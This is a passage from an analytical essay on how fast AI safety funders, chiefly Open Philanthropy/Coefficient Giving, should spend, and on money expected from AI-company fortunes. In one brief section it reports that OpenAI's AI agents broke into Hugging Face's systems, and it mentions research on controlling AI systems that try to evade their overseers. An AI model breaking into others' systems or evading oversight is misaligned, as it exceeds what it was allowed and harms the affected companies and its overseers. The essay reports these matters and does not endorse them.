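He did not think urgency meant spending as much as possible. Some people with very short timelines wanted him to maximise the amount granted and fund generously anything that could plausibly absorb money. Others wanted more alignment research and less policy work. He believes that following them would often have led to worse decisions, and he wouldn't wish for more of the first attitude even if AGI were now a year away. He compares himself to a trader who has to decide whether to buy a share and how to limit the risk, but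 doesn't need a full probability distribution over its future price. The comparison is a fair defence of his choice of projects, but it is less convincing for the size of a budget, because how much to keep for later depends directly on how much time is likely to be left.

### The pause of November 2022

Three months after Cotra brought her median forward to 2040, Open Philanthropy stopped making most new grants for AI safety.

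Open Philanthropy paused grants for financial reasons. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost value. Then FTX collapsed. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* gives a figure of $160 million for the FTX Foundation's giving by September, and a guess that 50% to 80% of it went to "longtermist" causes. Open Philanthropy used that word for its work on AI risk, pandemics and building the effective altruism community, and later renamed the category "global catastrophic risks". Many organisations that had relied on FTX now needed another funder, so Open Philanthropy had more applicants and less money. During the pause it still made some grants that were urgent and clearly good, most of them small. It lifted the pause around the end of the year.

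Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, published on 30 January, how he had set a new funding bar. The team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous eighteen months, and a number of FTX's, by comparing pairs of grants and asking which they would make if they could make only one. Sometimes they split a grant, because its first million dollars could be worth far more than its second. Karnofsky merged the rankings and divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. He could then see how much it would cost to fund everything down to a given tier.

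To decide how much the organisation could afford, he calculated what yearly spending would use up its longtermist money in 20 to 50 years, assuming that 30% to 50% of all its funds would go to these causes. After some discussion and "a heavy dose of intuition", staff agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

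About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy granted in those eighteen months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55% would have passed the new bar. He did not expect total spending to fall, because so many good projects had lost their other funder.

### Why the horizon was 20 to 50 years

Karnofsky remarked that the choice between 20 and 50 years made little difference to the yearly budget. He was right, but the difference grows quickly for periods shorter than 20 years. The first two rows of the table are his figures for a fund that earns 5% a year after inflation, and the last two extend the same calculation.

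| Time to spend everything | Share of the initial capital spent each year |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 5.5% |
| 20 years | 8% |
| 10 years | 13% |
| 5 years | 23% |

Karnofsky also wrote that spending could roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace. That implies spending at the time was about 4% of the longtermist money a year, less than the 5% he assumed the money would earn.

He did not cite an AGI forecast as the reason for the 20 years. He explained that, in theory, a funder should estimate the good each grant does per dollar and compare it with the worst grant it will ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but no result had convinced him to depart from his informal judgement. Instead, he assumed that good opportunities would grow faster than the money for a few years, and hoped that other funders would have arrived by the time Open Philanthropy's money ran out.

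Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, who works on AI alignment, asked him in the comments where the two numbers came from. Cirstea pointed to Metaculus forecasts of early AGI and asked whether it would be reasonable to plan to spend at least the AI money within five to ten years. The exchange appears on the EA Forum page *All of Bogdan Ionut Cirstea's Comments + Replies*.

Karnofsky answered that a median forecast of well under twenty years would not by itself justify spending everything within twenty years. The organisation might want extra money for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it would be much clearer what to do. Even a 10% to 25% chance that AI would come late was some reason to hold money back. Faster spending could be justified if the grants just below the funding bar were good enough, but he had looked at grants further down the ranking and didn't think they were.

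The last of these reasons matters most, because it would apply whenever AGI arrived. The first two are reasons to keep a reserve, but they don't establish how large it should be. With spending at 4% a year, nearly all the money was in the reserve.

### The plan to double, and the reply about staff

Open Philanthropy had meanwhile begun to reconsider how to divide money between catastrophic risks and global health. In March 2024 it announced that it would keep the higher bar and aim to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks "over the next few years", if it could find enough grants that were good enough. By then it had recovered about half of its 2022 losses. Spending on catastrophic risks had hardly increased in 2023 because it had focused on hiring.

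Berger estimated that the supply of grants above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though there were signs of a slowdown. At that rate, the supply doubles in about 21 months and more than triples in three years. A funder that takes three years to double its spending would have to turn down a growing share of the grants above its bar, or raise the bar again.

Cirstea called the plan potentially "wildly conservative". Cirstea estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year. Doubling that would bring it to at most $300 million, or less than 2% of a fortune assumed to exceed $20 billion. Many people who had thought hard about AGI had median forecasts of less than ten years until AGI, and a respectable share had medians of less than five.

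Luke Muehlhauser, one of Open Philanthropy's senior AI grantmakers, replied under the username lukeprog that the main reason for the low rate, at least for the time being, was "lack of staff capacity". He said the organisation was working hard to hire but could not find enough qualified people for its AI roles, and he encouraged anyone who wanted it to spend faster to apply.

### Commitments from 2024 to 2026

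Spending then rose much faster than planned. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in September, reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

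The growth surprised the organisation. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter that March, Berger had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time creating organisations that could use a lot of money later. Six months later, the giving was on course to reach almost three times the 2025 total.

Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, has led its AI work since March 2025, and the September post gives her reasons for the increase. Many experts now think that transformative AI may come sooner than they expected, potentially within a few years. Her own timelines have also shortened, because of the rapid progress of AI models, the spread of AI that writes software by itself, the leading companies' revenue growth and her own daily use of AI. Her second reason is that she expects a large number of new donors. Organisations need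 time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. This reason applies to every cause, and the organisation is also giving more to global health and farm animal welfare.

Oehlsen is uncertain when AGI will arrive and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if it comes late. Most of the AI teams specialise by subject and spread their grants across a range of possible arrival dates. In 2025 Claire Zabel, a longtime member of staff, set up a separate team to work out what the organisation should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Karnofsky had asked the same question years earlier as part of running the whole AI programme.

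### What share of the fortune this is

Calculating spending rates from these amounts requires an estimate of how much money Good Ventures and its founders have, which outsiders can only guess. In November 2022, Moskovitz remarked in a post quoted in *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* that Forbes put his wealth at about half of Bloomberg's figure. Cook and Corlouer used $17.8 billion as the total available to Open Philanthropy. By March 2024, assets were about a quarter below their level at the end of 2021.

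Berger wrote in March 2025 that Good Ventures was approaching the spending level that would use up its founders' money in their lifetimes. If they spend it over forty years and earn a 5% return, that level is 5.8% of the initial capital a year. Good Ventures gave roughly $570 million in 2024, which suggests a fortune of at least about $10 billion.

The table uses an assumed total of $10 billion to $20 billion throughout. It also uses the 2023 assumption that 30% to 50% of this money, or $3 billion to $10 billion, is for catastrophic risks. The last column shows how long the money for catastrophic risks would last if it earned 5% a year and spending stayed at that year's level.

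| Year | AI safety | AI safety and biosecurity | AI safety as a share of all assets | Both as a share of the catastrophic-risk money | Time until that money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $198 million | 0.8% to 1.7% | 2% to 7% | 29 years to never |
| 2025 | $351 million | $416 million | 1.8% to 3.5% | 4% to 14% | 9 years to never |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Over $1.15 billion | 5% to 10% | 12% to 38% | 3 to 12 years |

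Several things could make the true rates lower. Some of the money in these totals may have come from donors other than Good Ventures. The totals also count promises in the year the organisation makes them, including more than $70 million over two years that its staff recently recommended for the research group Redwood Research. The founders' shares may also have gained value since 2024. If the fortune were $30 billion in 2026, the AI safety total would be a little over 3% of it. The true rates could also be higher, because the AI totals may leave out some policy grants. The rates are therefore very uncertain, but the sixfold increase in two years does not depend on any estimate of the fortune.

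Forecasts changed well before spending did. For Cotra's August 2022 median of 2040, the simple formula with η = 1 gives a spending rate of 3.9%, almost exactly the 4% implied by the bar that Karnofsky set five months later. He hadn't derived the bar from her forecast, but his budget was no slower than the organisation's best-known forecaster would have suggested. It was slow only for people who expected AGI much sooner, and Open Philanthropy didn't reach a pace that suited their forecasts until 2025 or 2026. For a five-year median, the formula gives 14%, near the bottom of the 2026 range.

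### Whether slow spending reveals disbelief

One of the forum users who supported Cirstea in 2023 argued that someone who really believes in short timelines should spend the whole fund now, or invest it in something that will still be useful after AGI. Spreading grants over fifty years makes no sense, in this user's view, if AGI is twenty years away. By this reasoning, a funder that talks about short timelines but spends a few percent of its money a year doesn't believe what it says.

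The formula allows a rough test of the 2024 budget, in which Open Philanthropy committed 2% to 7% of its catastrophic-risk money. For a ten-year median, the formula gives 6% to 9%, or about 3.5% if η = 1 and money has an even chance of keeping its value after AGI. The budget was therefore compatible with a ten-year median. It is harder to reconcile with a five-year median, for which the formula gives about 7% even under those generous assumptions. A funder that believed in a five-year median and could spend freely would probably have spent more.

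There is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was short of staff, which may have limited its spending. According to *New roles on my team*, by 2020 or 2021 three people worked on technical safety grants and a fourth spent half their time on them. The first three all left for other jobs in 2021. For a while nobody was in overall charge, and Karnofsky handled the bigger grants while a colleague handled the smaller ones, until a new grantmaker started in October 2022. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, agreed with a critic that a lack of grantmakers had held the programme back for a year or two. He added that when staff looked for what they had been missing, they were somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready for funding.

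That explains why the budget was low in a given year, but not why the shortage lasted, because a funder decides how hard to recruit and how much money each staff member may give away. Berger conceded in Open Philanthropy's 2024 review that it had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks. The next year, Open Philanthropy admitted that it had been slow to adjust its spending to its own view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and said it was now catching up.

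The growth in 2026 also shows that staff time limits spending less strictly than Muehlhauser's reply suggested. Coefficient Giving still calls staff time its main constraint, yet it is on track to nearly triple its commitments within a year. Hiring alone can't explain that increase, and Coefficient Giving also simplified its approvals and made much larger grants. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, nearly equals the total for 2024. Coefficient Giving could probably have made some of these changes earlier, though the projects to fund may not have existed then.

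In his March 2026 letter, Berger recalled that he had at first doubted whether AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He wrote that in each of the last few years he had accepted that AI progress might not slow down while "on some level expecting that it probably would". He became sole chief executive in 2023, so for much of the slow period the person in charge did not fully expect short timelines. But no one person's beliefs set the budget, since his colleagues may have expected short timelines and Good Ventures had to agree to any large increase.

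Comparing programmes helps a little to separate the explanations. From 2024 to 2025, Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety and to biosecurity both more than doubled, while its other commitments grew by roughly a quarter to a third. A general decision to give faster would have raised all of them more evenly. Shorter timelines would favour AI safety, and perhaps biosecurity too, since AI may make biological weapons easier to build. But Berger had admitted to hiring too slowly in these same two programmes, so they also had the most catching up to do.

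## How much money the field can absorb

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can use well in a year. In AI safety, this depends on the number of people who can do research, the number who can start and run organisations, and the number who can judge proposals. A funder who expects AGI in five years can quickly decide to spend everything by then, but the results will depend on the field's capacity. A shorter timeline is a reason to increase that capacity, but it also leaves less time to do so.

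### More money than people

In *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, 2021), Benjamin Todd used rough estimates to compare the growth of money and people across all the causes that effective altruists support. Todd counted about $46 billion that donors had committed to giving, including $22.5 billion from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy and $16.5 billion from the founders of FTX. Donors were giving away about $420 million a year, or 0.9% of the total. That percentage is slightly too low, because the $420 million estimate dates from early 2020, before much of the wealth existed. At a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median view was that donors should aim for 3% a year.

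A funding overhang is money committed to a cause beyond what it can currently absorb. Todd illustrated it with deliberately simple numbers. Suppose the movement has $50 billion and 7,500 people, and donors employ 30% of them at $100,000 a year each, which costs $225 million a year. The $50 billion can pay out 2%, or $1 billion, a year forever, so $775 million a year is left with nobody to spend it on. The same calculation for 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, gives an overhang of $125 million a year.

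Short timelines make the overhang much larger. To spend the $50 billion in five years while the remaining money earns 7% a year, donors would have to give away $12.2 billion a year, but the payroll would still be $225 million. Spending it all on the movement's 7,500 members would mean more than $1.6 million a year for each. Donors can also pay people outside the movement, such as university researchers. Todd thought this was easier in biosecurity, which already had a conventional research community, than in AI safety, which had to build one.

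Despite the overhang, many people could not find jobs in the movement, because too few others could create them. Todd estimated that organisations advertised about 240 junior and supporting jobs a year, while perhaps 1,000 people early in their careers were looking for one. 80,000 Hours described three shortages in senior roles: people with ideas for large projects, people who could run those projects and hire staff, and grantmakers who could judge them. Todd would typically have preferred one more suitable person in such a role to a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million.

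Training more researchers doesn't help much without people to manage them, and funders can't approve projects that nobody has proposed. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Rohin Shah recalls few projects that were ready in 2020 to spend money on persuading people that AGI was close or dangerous.

### Why money for year three has to arrive in year one

Suppose a research organisation has 10 people who cost $300,000 each a year. It can at most double its staff each year, because somebody has to recruit, train and manage the new hires. AGI arrives at the end of the third year.

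| When the grant for growth arrives | Staff in year 1 | Staff in year 2 | Staff in year 3 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 20 | 40 | 80 | $42 million |
| Start of year 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 | $21 million |
| Start of year 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | $12 million |
| Never | 10 | 10 | 10 | $9 million |

A funder who wants this organisation to use $24 million in year three has to start funding its growth in year one. If the funder waits until year three, the organisation can use only $6 million that year. The funder's investments will have grown by 14% by then, but the extra money won't let the organisation hire any faster. The funder probably also has to commit money for later years in the first grant, since few people will leave a secure job for one that may end in twelve months.

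Growth takes up experienced staff's time because they have to train newcomers. If newcomers do half as much work in their first year, and experienced staff spend a fifth of their time teaching them, then 10 experienced staff and 10 newcomers do the work of 13 experienced people in year one. If AGI arrived at the end of that year, the funder would have doubled the cost for 30% more work. Over three years, the early grant pays for about three times as much work as no growth, at almost five times the cost. On a short enough timeline, growth can therefore add little work for the money, even though the funder has every reason to spend it before AGI arrives.

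### How the surplus became a shortage

Todd warned in 2021 that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, and that its founders would probably crash the price if they tried to sell much of their stake. The founders accounted for more than a third of the $46 billion, but at the time they were giving away only millions of dollars a year.

The FTX Future Fund began to change that in 2022. When FTX collapsed that November, organisations that had hired staff relying on the fund's grants lost the money to pay them.

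Todd's arithmetic would still have shown a surplus without FTX's $16.5 billion and with Good Ventures' $22.5 billion halved to reflect the fall in Open Philanthropy's assets that year. The remaining money could have provided $445 million a year, almost twice the $225 million payroll. Organisations ran short anyway, because they couldn't pay salaries with money a donor intended to give until somebody approved a grant. Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for grants, and no other funder was large enough to replace FTX.

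Even without FTX's own grants, funding for building the effective altruism movement and training people to work on its causes rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell to $117 million in 2023.

The number of good projects grew between 2021 and 2024. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares two rounds in which he recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 he saw few great opportunities and had enough money for all the good ones he found. In 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, they were consistently better, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. Earlier grants had probably trained some of the people behind those applications. A funder who held back in 2021 because the field couldn't absorb more money would have been right about that year, but might have left the field smaller in 2024.

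### The shortage of grantmakers

When Coefficient Giving recruited for its AI teams in spring 2026, it expected each new grantmaker to grant more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. It routinely hires fewer people than it planned, and when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the post often stays empty. The money that person would have granted usually goes unspent for another year.

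If each grantmaker gives away $30 million a year, it takes about 33 of them to give away $1 billion. In *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be Recommending More/Larger Grants?*, Karnofsky (2015) imagined about 20 grantmakers handling more than $400 million a year across all causes, or about $20 million each. Coefficient Giving now expects a new grantmaker to give away more than $20 million a year.

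Renewing a successful grantee's funding is relatively quick, but creating a new organisation takes far more work, because staff have to identify a gap, work out what kind of project would fill it and persuade someone to lead it. Coefficient Giving has shifted towards this slower work as its timelines have shortened, because nobody suitable was applying to fill some of the most important gaps. It closed an open call for proposals to free up staff time. Shorter timelines made Coefficient Giving want to spend faster, but also pushed it towards grants that take more staff time per dollar.

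The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on people who know the field, hired for a month or two, to recommend millions of dollars in grants. If that works, it is hard to see why Coefficient Giving can't do the same, or why well-regarded organisations that could each use another $10 million still don't have it.

Coefficient Giving gives several reasons for the unmet demand. Some organisations want other funders so that they don't depend on one, and others could use more money but not well enough to meet the bar for funding. Staff can't reassess every grantee every few months, and some applicants are still waiting to be reviewed. The shortage of staff explains only some of the unmet demand, because more grantmakers would shorten the queue and allow more frequent reassessments but wouldn't give organisations a second funder or make a project meet the bar.

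Coefficient Giving may also be recruiting from too small a pool. It has hired people straight from university who directed large amounts of money within eighteen months, but it can take on only so many beginners without more managers. One critic notes that the graduates it cites as examples all went to Harvard or Oxford. Another found hardly anyone on the field's AI grantmaking teams who had made grants outside effective altruism. Large foundations and aid agencies employ people with years of practice at judging proposals. Those people would need time to learn about AI safety, but the shortage of grantmakers has lasted for years.

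### Faster decisions and larger grants

Coefficient Giving got more out of its existing staff by shortening investigations and leaving more decisions to the people who know an applicant best. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. For example, staff approved an initial $10 million for a new institute 12 days after their first conversation about the grant. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, is setting up the institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

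The grants are also much larger. Coefficient Giving made most of its largest catastrophic-risk grants, those over $20 million, in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The largest it has ever made for AI safety is $160 million to Resolution, which works on mathematical and experimental methods for making AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution gets $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. This structure lets Coefficient Giving commit a large sum early and hold some of it back if the organisation can't use it.

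Existing grantees are expanding too. A grant of more than $70 million will let Redwood Research scale up its work on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade their overseers. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for computing power and higher salaries.

Coefficient Giving is looking for founders through *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. The project includes talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of the leading AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects.

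It is too early to judge most of the results, and Coefficient Giving treats its yearly totals only as a proxy for how many good opportunities it finds. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, cites Redwood as an example of what the money has already achieved. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate. Redwood could help because it already had people who understood such behaviour, so the investigation is better evidence of the value of years of earlier funding than of the latest grant.

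Resolution is a harder case because its grant at first moved people who already worked on AI safety. Its launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, lists founders from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Timaeus, a small research group. Other researchers from both joined them. They may achieve more together, with better pay and more computing power, and they plan to hire many others. But the institute's alignment team had also run a £30 million funding project, so the field may have gained a research organisation partly by losing experienced grantmakers.

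### The costs of spending too fast

In spring 2022, soon after the FTX Future Fund opened, some effective altruists worried that word of easy money had spread. They had heard of applicants who pretended to care about a cause, and of online groups that shared tips for getting through selection processes. One fellowship offered $50,000 scholarships with no conditions. Large rewards attract people who mainly want the money, and a grantmaker with less time for each application is less likely to notice them. The stories from 2022 don't show how much money was wasted, and FTX collapsed before the movement had worked out how to respond.

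Lavish spending can also put off people the field needs. Someone who joined a movement because it tried to get the most good out of every dollar may stop trusting it when its members travel and dine at donors' expense. High salaries are easier to defend. Resolution pays well above the norm for charities and universities because it competes with AI companies, although it can't match the equity they offer. At the low end of Todd's figures, paying each of 50 employees an extra $100,000 a year is worth the $5 million if it attracts two capable leaders who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

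In 2015, Karnofsky considered giving more money quickly by making many grants on gut feeling with little discussion. He wasn't sure this was a bad idea but decided against it, partly because grants keep taking up staff time after they are approved. Grantees want to know whether the funding will continue, and outsiders draw conclusions about the funder's priorities. He also doubted that his staff had better instincts than other rich donors, but thought few donors could build a large expert team.

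For the previous couple of years, Karnofsky had set no target for total giving. Spending is a poor measure of progress because it goes up when anything gets more expensive. If the 80-person organisation in the earlier example raised its costs per person by half, its funder would give away another $12 million a year without necessarily getting any more research. Coefficient Giving still says it aims to make progress on problems, not to move money, and it expects to turn down many good proposals. But it has also announced how much it expects to commit in 2026, and an announced figure can easily become a target.

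Fast growth can leave organisations dependent on the one funder that can move quickly. On rough public estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the money from the main AI safety grantmakers in 2025, and will supply a little over half in 2026 as others expand. It is Resolution's only initial funder, though Resolution hopes to find others once it has results. In 2016 Karnofsky wanted to avoid a reputation for filling the whole funding gap of every strong project, because other donors would then have little reason to take an interest. The research organisation FAR.AI has a broader funding base, having received commitments of more than $30 million from several funders in 2025, as *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes.

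Having several funders gives less protection if their fortunes rise and fall together. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. A crash could then hit most of the field's funders at once, as in 2022, but with far more people on the payroll.

### Answers to these objections

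A funder can move more money with the same staff by making larger grants. A grantmaker who approves 20 proposals a year moves $30 million if the average grant is $1.5 million, and $100 million if it is $5 million. Giving the extra money to teams with a good record means funding groups the grantmaker knows better than most new applicants. This works only while those teams can grow without doing worse work, so it is useful to tie payments to hiring.

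Delayed growth at the grantee and lost staff time are better reasons for funders to decide quickly than the risk that AGI will arrive before a grant is paid. With a five-year median and a constant hazard rate, there is about a 7% chance that AGI arrives during a six-month investigation and a 1.6% chance that it arrives during a six-week one. If delay had no other drawback, a six-month investigation would be worthwhile whenever it made the grant 10% better. But an organisation that doubles in size every year will be 29% smaller at any later date if it starts growing six months late. A longer investigation also takes staff time that could go to other grants.

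Open Philanthropy's staff came to regret some effects of moving slowly. Karnofsky had expected the careful approach of 2015 to mean only a few extra years of low giving, during which opportunities wouldn't get much worse. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, he said he was still keeping grants at a little over $100 million a year so that the organisation could get used to that scale. A delay of a few years would use up most of the time available under a five-year median forecast for transformative AI, though it matters little if transformative AI is probably decades away. *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* later called it a mistake not to have hired faster and argued harder for promising grants that were difficult to evaluate.

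Funders can also let other people choose the grants, which is called regranting. Manifund, a platform whose regrantors decide independently, made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, with the equivalent of one full-time employee. The average grant was about $26,000, and giving away $1 billion at that size would take about 39,000 grants. Regranting on this scale is useful for trying out new people and projects, some of which may later need millions, but it can't replace large grants.

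Lightcone Commons, a platform run by the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to larger amounts. Funders who like the same project split the cost. They can also follow the recommendations of outside evaluators, who receive 2% of the money that funders allocate through them, or $100,000 on $5 million. This fee could attract good judges who don't want a permanent job at a foundation, but it also gives evaluators a reason to attract as much money as possible, the incentive Karnofsky avoided by setting no target.

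Regranting organisations also take time to build. In global health, Coefficient Giving is offering to pay to set up new funds that could each handle more than $100 million from other donors (Budiman, 2026, *Request for Proposals*). The grants last up to two or three years. An AI safety funder with a five-year timeline would have to start such funds almost immediately to get much use from them.

Another answer is to find something that can use huge amounts of money without needing many more grantmakers. Karnofsky's staff looked for this in 2018. The best candidate they found for reducing the risk of human extinction was technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly during a pandemic, which they thought could absorb more than $10 billion. Their very rough estimate was $245 trillion for each extinction prevented, so $10 billion would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 24,500.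 Karnofsky expected most grants to do better than that, but staff could compare grants against the estimate.

In AI safety, computing power may be the closest equivalent, because an organisation can buy more of it much faster than it can train people. Resolution plans to spend part of its grant on AI systems that do some of the research. If those systems work well, the same number of researchers could use far more money. People would still have to choose the problems and check the answers, and Resolution is hiring for that work now.

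## How expected AI fortunes change spending today

A funder can have a good reason to give faster even if AGI is far off. If other donors are about to bring much more money to a cause, a dollar will probably do less good later than it does now.

Suppose donors give a cause $1 billion a year in total, and new donors might raise that to $4 billion in three years. If they do, and η = 1, a dollar given then does a quarter as much good as a dollar given today. A 5% annual return makes a saved dollar 16% larger by then, so waiting does 29% as much good as giving now. If the new donors never appear, waiting does 16% more good than giving now. Giving now is therefore better if the chance that they appear is above 18%.

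Trammell's patient donor waits because other donors will spend their money first. With AI fortunes, the other donors are expected to get their money later, so the donor who already has money should spend first. As that donor gives more now, today's best opportunities run out, and the advantage of giving now shrinks until a dollar does equal good in either period. Economists call balancing spending in this way smoothing.

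### How much money is coming

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, drew wide attention to the money AI companies were creating for charity. Her essay, *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy*, estimated that this money could add at least $37 billion a year to giving, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

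Berger discussed the essay that July with Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who studies philanthropy. Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient Giving helps to fund, published their conversation as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion and called spending around 10% a year "not a crazy assumption". That would be $40 billion a year, which is five times what the Gates Foundation spends and about as much as the US government cut from foreign aid in 2025.

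Reich replied that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year, including during earlier waves of new fortunes. The table shows annual giving at each rate, both from $400 billion and from what would remain if AI companies lost 80% of their value, the crash Chen asked grantmakers about.

| Share given each year | From $400 billion | From $80 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 billion | $0.8 billion |
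| 1.5% | $6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 5% | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| 10% | $40 billion | $8 billion |

The choice between 1% and 10% matters more than the crash, but the two rates may measure different things. Reich's 1% seems to be a share of everything rich people own, while Berger's 10% is a share of money already set aside for charity. US foundations distribute about 8% of their assets a year, so 10% is plausible for money already in a foundation, but much less certain for shares that an employee has only promised to give.

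Reich also described how the estimate could be too low. Donors who expect AGI within ten or twenty years, and expect it to end material scarcity, have a reason to give before charity is less needed. He thought the total could then reach $50 billion or even $100 billion a year.

Most of this money will probably go to other causes. If AI safety received 5% of $40 billion, it would get $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to it in 2026. At Reich's lower rate, the same share would be $200 million a year, which would hardly change an existing funder's plans.

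### The OpenAI Foundation's pace

Roughly half of Berger's $400 billion belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. At the end of 2025, the foundation held $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Nearly all of the $41 million it granted that year went to 208 community organisations in the United States. In a second round in October 2026, it gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits working on community services, the arts and local journalism, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

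The foundation has also promised $25 billion for health research and for technical work on making AI safe and reliable, according to *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 新浪财经 (Sina Finance). At the 2026 pace of about $1 billion a year, keeping that promise would take 25 years.

Critics call this far too slow for a foundation tied to a company whose leaders think AGI is close. The simple spending formula supports them. With η = 1 and a median AGI forecast ten years away, it gives a spending rate of 6.9% a year, or nearly $12 billion. The foundation's 0.6% would match a median forecast more than a century away.

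The foundation has some good reasons for spending slowly in 2026. Its assets grew about twelvefold in a single year, and no grantmaking team can grow that fast. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the foundation would have to find private buyers for many of them. Its mission also covers what happens after AGI, and it may expect its money to still be useful then. The first two reasons will get weaker every year. Reich advised the foundation not to be afraid to hire, and Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation, subject to the 5% payout rule.

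Outsiders know little about when the board expects AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a director and expects it soon, but most of the other directors have not published forecasts. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's restructuring, points out that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, is one of the two exceptions. Directors who sit on both boards may not want the foundation to sell many shares before the company goes public. The foundation's board could therefore choose to spend slowly regardless of when its members expect AGI.

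### Anthropic's donors after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Two trading days later, the price was $87.64.

Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that 5% of its shares would go into a new Public Benefit Fund. About half of its staff have pledged shares to charity through a donation programme, and Anthropic adds one or three shares for each one pledged, depending on how long the employee has worked there. The seven founders have promised 80% of their equity to charity.

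| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Staff pledges and company match | Founders' 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $59 (last private round) | $50 billion | $47 billion | $79 billion |
| $83 (sale price) | $70 billion | $66 billion | $112 billion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $94 billion | $89 billion | $151 billion |
| $87.64 (23 November) | $74 billion | $70 billion | $118 billion |

These values follow from share counts in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The staff column is the least reliable because it uses a press estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion and would receive $53 billion in matches at a price of $95.

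At the 23 November price, the three promises were worth about $263 billion. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion gives $430 billion, close to Berger's estimate in July. The two figures agree partly by coincidence, because Anthropic didn't announce the Public Benefit Fund until October.

Very little of this money can reach charities yet. Most of the staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for many of theirs. Anthropic has published no timetable for the Public Benefit Fund, which is a company it owns outright, not a separate charity. The founders' promise is the largest and the least binding. Canelakes reports that Anthropic, in its filing for the listing, called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom.

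AI safety organisations may receive little money from the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic says it does its safety research in-house, and its examples for the fund are large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to groups such as workers affected by AI. Anthropic's staff may be more interested in independent safety work, but global health and animal welfare charities also hope for their support.

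Charities are preparing for the money without relying on it. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has built up a supply chain to provide many more phones. That investment will be useful even if the new donors are slow to give. A charity that hired hundreds of people for the same reason would be taking a much bigger risk.

### The $1 billion for GiveWell

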